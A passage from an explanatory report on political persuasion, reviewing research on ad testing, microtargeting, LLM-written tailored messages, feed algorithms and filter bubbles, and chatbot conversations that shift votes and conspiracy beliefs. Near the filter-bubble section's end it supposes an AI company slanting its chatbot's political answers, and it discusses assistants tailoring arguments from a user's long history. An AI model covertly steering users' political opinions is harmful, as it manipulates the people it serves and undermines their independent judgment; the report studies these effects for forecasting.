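Tappin and colleagues also simulated a less common kind of campaign that aimed to move people to the left on any of several issues and could choose which issue to raise with each person. Targeting clearly beat broadcasting untested advertisements, but it did no better than showing everyone the advertisement that tested best. A plausible explanation is that the same advertisement was the most persuasive for most kinds of people, as in the top half of the table. In the immigration campaign, every advertisement argued for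 the same policy, and different arguments seem to have suited different people.

A real political campaign would struggle to train such a model because campaigns rarely get reliable information about how the people they targeted voted. A company selling products on Facebook, by contrast, learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News.

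### What testing gains without tailoring

A campaign can improve its advertising considerably by testing several messages and showing everyone the best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 survey experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and over 500,000 people. The researchers had access to the complete archive, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results.

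The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020 and 0.8 points in that year's presidential race, measured immediately after viewing. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, or roughly half the average. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten advertisements would be nearly 80% more effective than the average one.

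Campaigns can't easily guess which advertisement will work best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the advertisements for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features. A feature predicted success consistently in only one of 39 comparisons across elections. In that one, pushier advertisements did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't do more for votes. The psychologist Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when judging how it will affect people unlike them.

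Hewitt and colleagues estimated the value of testing by simulating a Senate campaign whose untested television advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent. Each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and each test participant costs $2.50. With a budget of $1 million, testing adds 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that untested advertising would win, a gain of 32%. With $5 million, it adds 15,197 votes to 25,000, a gain of 61%. The simulation assumes that advertisements keep the same relative strength on air as in surveys, which nobody has checked across a large number of advertisements.

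Language models could bring some of this gain to smaller campaigns, because drafting messages with them costs almost nothing. Testing those drafts on people would still cost money.

In the archive, advertisements also moved independents somewhat more than partisans, and men and women about equally. This may be a reason to spend more on reaching independents, but not necessarily to send them a different message.

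### When a language model does the tailoring

Tappin and colleagues could choose only among finished advertisements. A language model can write a new message for each person and might find appeals that no campaign had prepared.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 8,000 people supplied ten facts about themselves, including age, education, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages on renewable energy, NATO, digital privacy or sanctions on China. Some read a message tailored to their true characteristics, some read one tailored to false ones, and others read the best message GPT-4 could write without personal data.

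All three kinds of message persuaded people, but accurately tailored messages showed no advantage over untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more of the ten facts did not help. Gilbert + Tobin report that messages tailored to false characteristics were half as effective as the untailored one. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only true and false tailoring, they might have concluded that personal data doubles a message's effect, even though GPT-4 did just as well without any.

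Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view through a generic message, a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, or a short conversation. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one.

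Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. If tailoring had added 70%, as it did for Tappin and colleagues, the difference would have been 1.8 to 2.8 points, and Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected it. A gain of one third would have been 0.8 to 1.3 points, which they could easily have missed.

Argyle and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests one reason for the null result. They had another model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries of generic and tailored texts overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had changed the presentation for each reader but made much the same argument. Argyle and colleagues allow that tailoring might be more effective with some piece of information that is hard to obtain. An experiment with 19 models, discussed later, also found that personalisation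 added little.

### Ratings and debates

Other researchers have reported clearer gains from tailoring by language models, but many of them asked people how persuasive a message seemed rather than measuring whether it changed their minds.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political advertisements matched to people's personalities. People rated the advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the match was closer. The paper estimates that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. Moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more, though a sensible campaign would not send anyone the worst match. People counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale, so neither figure is an estimate of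 votes or changed opinions.

The effect on ratings seems robust. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it persisted despite pop-up warnings about the targeting. But ratings can change without behaviour changing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

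According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages about topics such as exercise, the environment and charity were more influential when they fitted the reader's profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) treats this as evidence about perceived persuasiveness. Its own two experiments measured donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. In the experiment where personalisation worked, the human writers wrote for their own demographic group, which is probably easier than writing for several groups.

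In a debate experiment with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had personal information about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also reports that GPT-4's odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. These appear to be the same result in two forms, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 81% higher than even odds.

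This comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it doesn't isolate the gain from tailoring. Measuring that gain would require comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data. A success rate also doesn't show how far opinions moved, so a forecaster can't add 81% to an effect measured in percentage points. Personal data may still be more useful in a debate, where the model can adapt its next argument to an objection, than in a single message.

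### Advertisements on live platforms

The most famous evidence for personality targeting comes from three field experiments with real advertising, which reached over 3.5 million people (Matz et al., 2017, *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*). Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience, which they inferred from online behaviour. Matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

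People need much less persuasion to click on an advertisement or buy a product than to change a political opinion. The percentages are also relative, so if one person in 10,000 would have bought the product anyway, a 50% increase adds one buyer per 20,000 people.

A more serious problem is that advertising platforms choose who sees each advertisement instead of assigning people at random. Meta predicts who will respond to an advertisement and shows it to those people. Suppose its system finds keener shoppers for an advertisement matched to extraverts than for the unmatched version. The matched advertisement will then sell more even if its wording persuades nobody. Boegershausen and colleagues (2025) showed that even Meta's own tool for comparing advertisements has this flaw. The tool divides the audience into separate groups, but the delivery system then chooses whom to reach within each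 group.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues encountered the same problem in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, a 2026 test of advertisements written by language models, and do not present their results as causal estimates of persuasion. They promoted a non-political newspaper article to women, men, young adults and older adults in Britain. Some advertisements adapted their tone to the audience, some added themes meant to appeal to it, and others emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest it. The researchers counted likes, comments, shares and saves.

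Overall, none of these strategies significantly increased engagement, though the raw figures varied between groups. Among women, 27% of those reached engaged with the advertisement in an adapted tone, against 21% for the untailored text. Among young adults the figures were 26% and 20%, but among older adults they were 14% and 19%. The experiment allowed twelve such comparisons, so any one gap is weak evidence on its own. An image with no text also engaged 26% of women, so the untailored text may have been weak.

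Tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw the advertisements. In further tests, El Fraihi and colleagues left the choice of audience entirely to Meta. An image with no text went to an audience that was 63% male, but adding text in a tone adapted for women cut the male share to 54%. Emphasising details likely to interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. A tone meant for people aged 55 and over cut their share from 14% to 8%, the opposite of what was intended. A model's wording can therefore change one term in the population formula, the share of people reached, without changing the effect per person reached.

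### How much to add for personalisation

A reasonable forecast is that tailoring a message to facts such as age, party and education would raise its effect per person reached by about 10% over the best untailored message, with a range from 0 to 70%. The direct tests with language models suggest a gain near zero, but they could have missed a modest one. The top of the range is what Tappin and colleagues found when the campaign had one policy to promote and plenty of test data, although the gain was larger for immigration alone. A 3-point effect on a ballot measure would become 3.3 points, or 5.1 at the top of the range.

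The gain from tailoring should be closer to zero in a general election, because the baseline already includes some targeting, and removing list-targeted ads from Facebook in 2020 had no reliable effect.

Tailoring should add more when compared with a campaign that does not test its messages. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that testing alone could add 30% to 60% for a well-funded campaign. A forecaster should attribute this gain to testing, since the campaign could get it without any personal data.

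These numbers may not apply to an assistant that has talked with someone almost every day for a year. Such an assistant may know why the person holds an opinion, whom they trust and which arguments have already failed, none of which appears in a list of ten demographic and political facts. It also sees how the person responds to each argument. But it could misjudge the person, and people may resent the tailoring if they notice it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research in which users often missed personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

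Researchers have barely tested this kind of personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. The main experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far less capable than current ones, though a better model should improve untailored messages too. Until better evidence exists, a forecaster could keep the 10% estimate for assistants with long histories of their users but give more weight to gains above 70%. A good test would recruit consenting people who already use an assistant, randomly assign whether the same model can access each person's history, and compare the two groups' opinions several weeks later.

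## Reading the evidence on filter bubbles and news exposure

Tailoring changes how a message is written. A company that runs a search engine or a social media feed can also decide which messages people see, and Pariser worried about this second power. When he warned about filter bubbles, he claimed that algorithms narrow what people see, that they narrow it a lot, and that the narrowing changes what people think. Researchers have since tested all three claims. Their results bear on AI persuasion because a chatbot that answers a question about politics also chooses what to include.

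### What algorithms add and leave out

The first large tests used records of the websites people visited. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. People's news was further apart ideologically when they reached it through social networks and search engines than when they went to news sites directly. But social networks and search engines also brought people more articles from the side they liked less. These findings can both be true if people who go directly to the news usually visit one mainstream outlet, while a feed adds articles from both sides but more from the reader's own. Most of the reading began on the home pages of people's favourite outlets, which they had chosen themselves.

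Robertson and colleagues (2023) studied Google Search, which is closer to Pariser's own example. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they recorded which news sources it showed people, which results those people clicked and which sites they visited overall. The sources people chose matched their own politics more closely, and were more often unreliable, than the ones Google had shown them.

On Facebook, researchers could compare the algorithmic feed with one that had no algorithm. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises several experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 election. Three of them changed the feed, and the table shows the share of posts that then came from "like-minded" sources (friends, pages and groups that Meta's software classified as sharing the user's politics) and from opposing ones. The rest came from sources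 near the middle.

| Feed | Like-minded | Opposing | Like-minded posts per opposing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

Removing Facebook's ranking algorithm cut like-minded and opposing content by about a tenth each. The algorithm therefore favoured partisan sources over neutral ones, but it hardly changed the balance between like-minded and opposing content. That balance came mostly from people's choice of friends, pages and groups, although the algorithm may have suggested some of these earlier.

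X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred American users in 2023. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. The algorithm therefore moved both groups towards conservative content, whereas a filter bubble would have moved them apart. In the formula for population shift, this raises one-sidedness for the whole audience. For posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured the user's own side. It also cut posts by news organisations from 27% of the feed to 11%.

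### How narrow people's news is

Most Americans' online news is fairly mixed. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) calculated the average slant of the websites each person visited and compared Democrats with Republicans. The two parties' distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016. A small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of visits to slanted sites.

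Facebook is more divided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports data on every active adult user in the United States, about 231 million people a month. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. If people are in an echo chamber when more than three quarters of their posts come from like-minded sources, then 20.6% of users were in one, or nearly 48 million people.

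González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) looked only at political news on Facebook and found strong segregation. For each news site, they calculated the conservative share of the audience. Their index is the average of that share across the sites conservatives saw, minus the average across the sites liberals saw. It is 0 if both groups see the same sites in the same proportions, and 1 if they have none in common. Iyer reports an index of about 0.35. The researchers left users near the political middle out of both groups, which makes the index higher than it would be for the whole public.

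Segregation was higher among the posts that appeared in users' feeds than among the posts they could have seen, and higher still among the posts they clicked, liked or shared. Ranking and personal choice both seem to have contributed. Pages and groups, which people join largely because of shared interests and views, were more segregated than friends.

The index was higher still when the researchers counted single stories instead of whole sites. To see why, suppose liberals and conservatives read the same newspaper equally often, so its audience is evenly split and the index for sites is 0. The paper runs two stories. Liberals make up 90% of one story's readers, and conservatives make up 90% of the other's. The average story a conservative reads then has an audience that is 82% conservative, while the average story a liberal reads has one that is 18% conservative, so the index for stories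 is 0.64. Studies that count only sites or domains can show whether the two sides use the same outlets, but they miss this sorting within outlets. Pariser worried that people no longer share the same facts, and single stories are the better unit for studying that.

However, these percentages describe a small part of what people see. Only about 14% of the 1.2 million people Flaxman and colleagues began with read at least ten news articles in three months. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. The average participant in the control group of Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw 267 posts a day, of which about 18 would be political at the median rate. Political misinformation is rarer still, "a tiny part of the social media ecosystem" according to *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. On X, by contrast, about half of all posts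 were political among the users Gauthier and colleagues recorded, so the same change to an algorithm could have a much larger effect there.

### Changing the feed, or leaving it

The Meta experiments also measured what people thought. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months from late September 2020. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, turnout or polarisation, including affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

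In the experiment that removed reshared posts, users saw less political news and, by one measure, knew less about recent events. Their polarisation, trust in the media and confidence in political institutions did not detectably change.

People often cite both results as evidence against the filter bubble, but the experiments mainly tested how ranking and viral posts affect opinion. Neither changed the ratio of like-minded to opposing sources. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues halved that ratio, so it is a much better test of the bubble.

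In that experiment, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users for three months. The average participant in this group saw 92 such posts a day instead of 143. After the election, the researchers measured eight kinds of attitude, including ideological extremity, affective polarisation and beliefs about election misconduct. They could rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on any of them, or 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and candidate ratings, was 0.056 SD in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, as people who saw less from like-minded sources aligned slightly more with their own side. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for multiple testing.

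Participants also partly undid the change. They were more likely to click on, like or share each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing post.

A stronger intervention is to take people off the platform. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to stay off for one week. They then estimated the effect of quitting entirely, compared with ordinary use, on the people who quit because of the payment.

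Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 SD, with an interval from about 0 to 0.062, and the result was not significant after correction. Any effect on turnout was smaller than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The clearest change was that people who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events, by 0.098 SD. They may also have become slightly better at spotting false claims. Quitting may also have reduced votes for Trump, but this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

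Fewer than 0.2% of the people Meta invited ended up in the main Facebook sample. People willing to give up Facebook for $150 may be the ones it influences least, so the results are less certain for heavy users who would refuse the offer.

### Steering people on YouTube

Critics have said that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. Some describe a filter bubble of similar videos, and others a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme ones. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site so that they could control the recommendations. Nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments, which used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

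In three of these, each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. A balanced algorithm recommended two videos from each side, while a slanted one recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions on the two policies barely moved. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 2 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and nearly all the results were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 3 points to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video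 5 points. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed people videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, without letting them choose, and again found no substantial effect.

The videos themselves could persuade. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different views from those who started with a conservative one. In each of the first three experiments, Liu and colleagues found differences two or three times the smallest effect they could reliably detect for the algorithm. The recommendations may have had less effect because the slanted algorithm replaced only one video in four. An algorithm must change much of what a person watches before even persuasive videos produce a visible difference between groups.

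### Two experiments on X

Two experiments on X did change opinions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied how much hostile content people saw, rather than the partisan balance of their feeds. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down people's feeds in one experiment and added flagged posts in the other. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

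Reducing hostile posts made people 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale, and adding them made people 2.5 points colder. Both intervals come close to zero (0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8), but the effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the change. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

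The size of the intervention may explain why this experiment found an effect on affective polarisation when those on Facebook did not. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds on X, and moving them down cut exposure to them by 91%. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources on Facebook, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the change on X was much larger.

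In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and affective polarisation did not change. Switching it off had no significant effect on the index. The estimate was 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, with a standard error of about 0.02, which rules out a reversal of more than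 about 0.03 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then chose to follow. After seven weeks with the algorithm, users' *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had stayed without it. Turning the algorithm off does not remove accounts that someone already follows. If this is right, Meta's experiments could have found nothing because participants had used the algorithm for years and it had already shaped their lists of friends and pages.

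This is a serious objection to treating the Facebook results as proof that feed algorithms never matter. But people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality. Facebook also devotes far less of its feed to politics. The explanation works less well for people who left Facebook altogether, since they also lost contact with the accounts they followed. Their opinions hardly changed in five or six weeks, which could mean either that Facebook had not shaped those opinions much or that opinions outlast the exposure that formed them.

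### Fox News

A television experiment tested a larger change in what people see. Broockman and Kalla recruited regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week during September 2020. Most participants were committed Republicans, whom a campaign would not expect to persuade.

Even so, their views changed. Compared with the control group, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They had learned about events that Fox covered little, which fits Broockman and Kalla's explanation that campaigns work when they give people information they do not already have. Once the payments stopped, most participants returned to their old viewing habits, and two months later the effects had largely faded.

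The original expansion of Fox News suggests that a lasting change in the news available to people can shift votes. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the channel in about a fifth of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared over 9,000 towns with and without it and estimated that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Cable companies did not choose the towns at random, so the estimate depends on the towns being otherwise comparable. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the channel's availability was largely unrelated to earlier voting once they controlled for other characteristics of the towns.

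Fox shifted the total vote in towns that had it only slightly because most people there did not watch it, but its effect on viewers was much larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. Even the low end exceeds the 2 points suggested earlier as an outer limit for advertising in the final weeks of a general election.

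### Three objections to the null results

**A few weeks may be too short to show an effect.** Someone who has used Facebook for 15 years may change little after three months of a different feed. Liu and colleagues reply that short exposures often have effects in experiments. They reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds. The advertisements in Tappin and colleagues' study of targeting lasted 52 seconds on average and moved opinions on immigration. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of their experiment depended on how long someone had used Facebook.

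These replies show that an effect could have appeared quickly, but not that small effects fail to add up. Whether they do depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a one-sided feed moves opinion by 0.03 SD every three months, which would have been hard to distinguish from zero in these experiments. If half of the accumulated effect fades each quarter, the total levels off at 0.06 SD. If only a tenth fades, it levels off at 0.3 SD. In general:

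long-run effect = effect per period / share that fades per period

No experiment has measured how the effects of social media fade over several years. The CNN experiment suggests that effects fade quickly once people return to their old habits. The spread of Fox News suggests that they can accumulate, or at least persist, when exposure continues.

**Each experiment changed only its participants' feeds.** A participant who quit Facebook still talked to friends who used it, read newspapers that covered what went viral there, and voted for politicians who campaigned on it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing Facebook for everyone could have wider effects that their experiment could not detect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues faced the same limitation, because people with a chronological feed saw posts from friends whose feeds were still algorithmic.

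Experiments on individuals cannot answer this objection, but comparisons between whole communities partly can, because they include the effects of conversation among neighbours. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns with and without Fox News and found an effect of less than 1 percentage point of vote share. Their comparison could not measure effects that reached both groups of towns equally, such as a change in how other networks covered politics or how a party chose its candidates.

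Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, largely to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes meant the control group in the chronological feed experiment was not using Facebook's normal algorithm. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election.

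Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would normally have contained only about 22% less than the chronological one. The size of the correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only part of the experiment.

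The researchers had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but they had not mentioned the emergency changes. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the changes, while the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that the researchers had not widely discussed the subject.

The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding that opinions hardly moved less. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, the measures applied to the treatment and control groups alike, though they may have removed some of the most inflammatory posts from both, leaving a smaller effect to detect. The deactivation experiment ended the day after the election, before most of the decline that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Liu and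 colleagues ran their experiments on their own website, where no platform could change the algorithm, and still found little effect.

### Using this record in a forecast about AI

Control over what people see has changed their opinions less than many people assumed in 2011. When a service changes what it shows people for a few weeks or months, a forecaster could start with an effect of 0 to 0.05 standard deviations (SD) on its users if politics is a small part of what they do there. If politics is a large part and the selection leans the same way for everyone, as on X, 0.05 to 0.15 SD is more reasonable. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25, these ranges are about 0 to 1 point and 1 to 4 points. The higher range relies heavily on one experiment with one platform's algorithm. Both ranges describe effects on users, so a population forecast must also account for the share of people who use the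 service.

An AI company that slanted its chatbot's political answers would have similar control, and its influence would also depend on how people used the chatbot. Someone who uses it mainly for recipes and spreadsheets would rarely see those answers, so a forecaster should look for data on how often people raise political subjects rather than count every user as exposed. People can also switch to other services. When Guess, Malhotra and colleagues took away the algorithmic feed, some users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

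A chatbot that agreed with each user would create a kind of filter bubble, so a forecaster would need to estimate its effect on each side separately. A chatbot that leaned the same way with everyone could shift average opinion nationally. The Facebook experiments mainly tested filter bubbles, while X's algorithm in 2023 was closer to leaning the same way with everyone.

The long-run formula suits assistants that people use for years better than the result of any short experiment does. A forecaster could take the effect measured over three months, try several rates of fading, and report the range of results. For example, an effect of 0.05 SD per quarter would level off at 0.1 SD if half fades each quarter, and at 0.25 SD if a fifth does. The rate of fading should be lower if the assistant also changes which other sources people turn to, because those sources may keep influencing them after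 they stop using the assistant.

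## Measuring how persuasive an AI conversation is once it takes place

Researchers have measured how far chatbots move people's opinions in tens of thousands of conversations. These experiments estimate the effect of each conversation, but they don't measure how many people would start one without being paid.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in three countries. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for one of them. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris model (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The same comparison gave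 gaps of 10.0 points before Canada's 2025 election and 9.9 points before Poland's.

Each of these gaps is the difference between the effects of two models that argued for opposite sides. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. The halved figures are the right ones to compare with results from advertising experiments, which usually compare people who saw an advertisement with people who saw no political message.

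The American conversations were partly about the candidates' personalities, and talking about personality was about half as persuasive as talking about policy. Even the policy conversations produced a gap of only about 3.8 points, so the topic explains little of the difference between countries. Kalla and Broockman's explanation of weak campaign effects may account for more of it, since by late 2024 few American voters had much left to learn about Trump.

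When Lin and colleagues told the models not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland lowered the gap by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This fits the small gains from tailoring in other experiments.

A smaller experiment, with 501 people, used a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it, or about 11 points in each direction. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" compared with a control group, but there were only 99 of them, so the interval is wide, from 6 to 24 points. Campaign contact also works better on ballot measures than in presidential races.

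### Why points on a preference scale are not votes

Suppose a conversation moves 100 voters by an average of 2 points on a 0 to 100 preference scale. That average could come from ten firm opponents each moving from 10 to 30, with no votes changed, or from 20 waverers each moving from 45 to 55, with all 20 switching sides. A 2-point average shift is therefore not the same as a shift of 2 percentage points in vote share.

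Lin and colleagues therefore also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump differed by 2.2 points. The corresponding differences were 8.4 and 9.8 points in Canada, and 9.5 and 6.3 points in the first round in Poland. These vote shifts were about as large as the preference shifts, but that may not hold in another election. They also measure only how people said they would vote, and the American analysis was exploratory.

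Halving the American figures gives 1.1 to 1.5 points per conversation. The single advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. David Rand, one of the researchers on the chatbot experiments, told Scientific American that the chatbots had "not a huge effect" but a substantially bigger one than campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025) likewise concluded in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from advertising. That seems fair for Canada, Poland and the ballot measure. For the American presidential race, the best guess is that a conversation was about twice as persuasive as one advertisement, but the interval for advertisements reaches 2.1 points, so the two could be equal.

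### Conspiracy beliefs

The largest early effects were on beliefs about facts. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons with evidence. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

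*Science* later published an expression of concern about the article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. It said that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. *Science* was evaluating those results when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

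Newer studies have also found that conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the two experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. Most people still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations also reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed such claims.

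An independent team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), tested chatbot conversations about Covid-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when the researchers told them it was a human. In contrast, the label made no difference in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, and *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the dialogues about equally effective under either label. People may be warier of an AI on matters of health. But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in the group told it was a human may have been more trusting in general.

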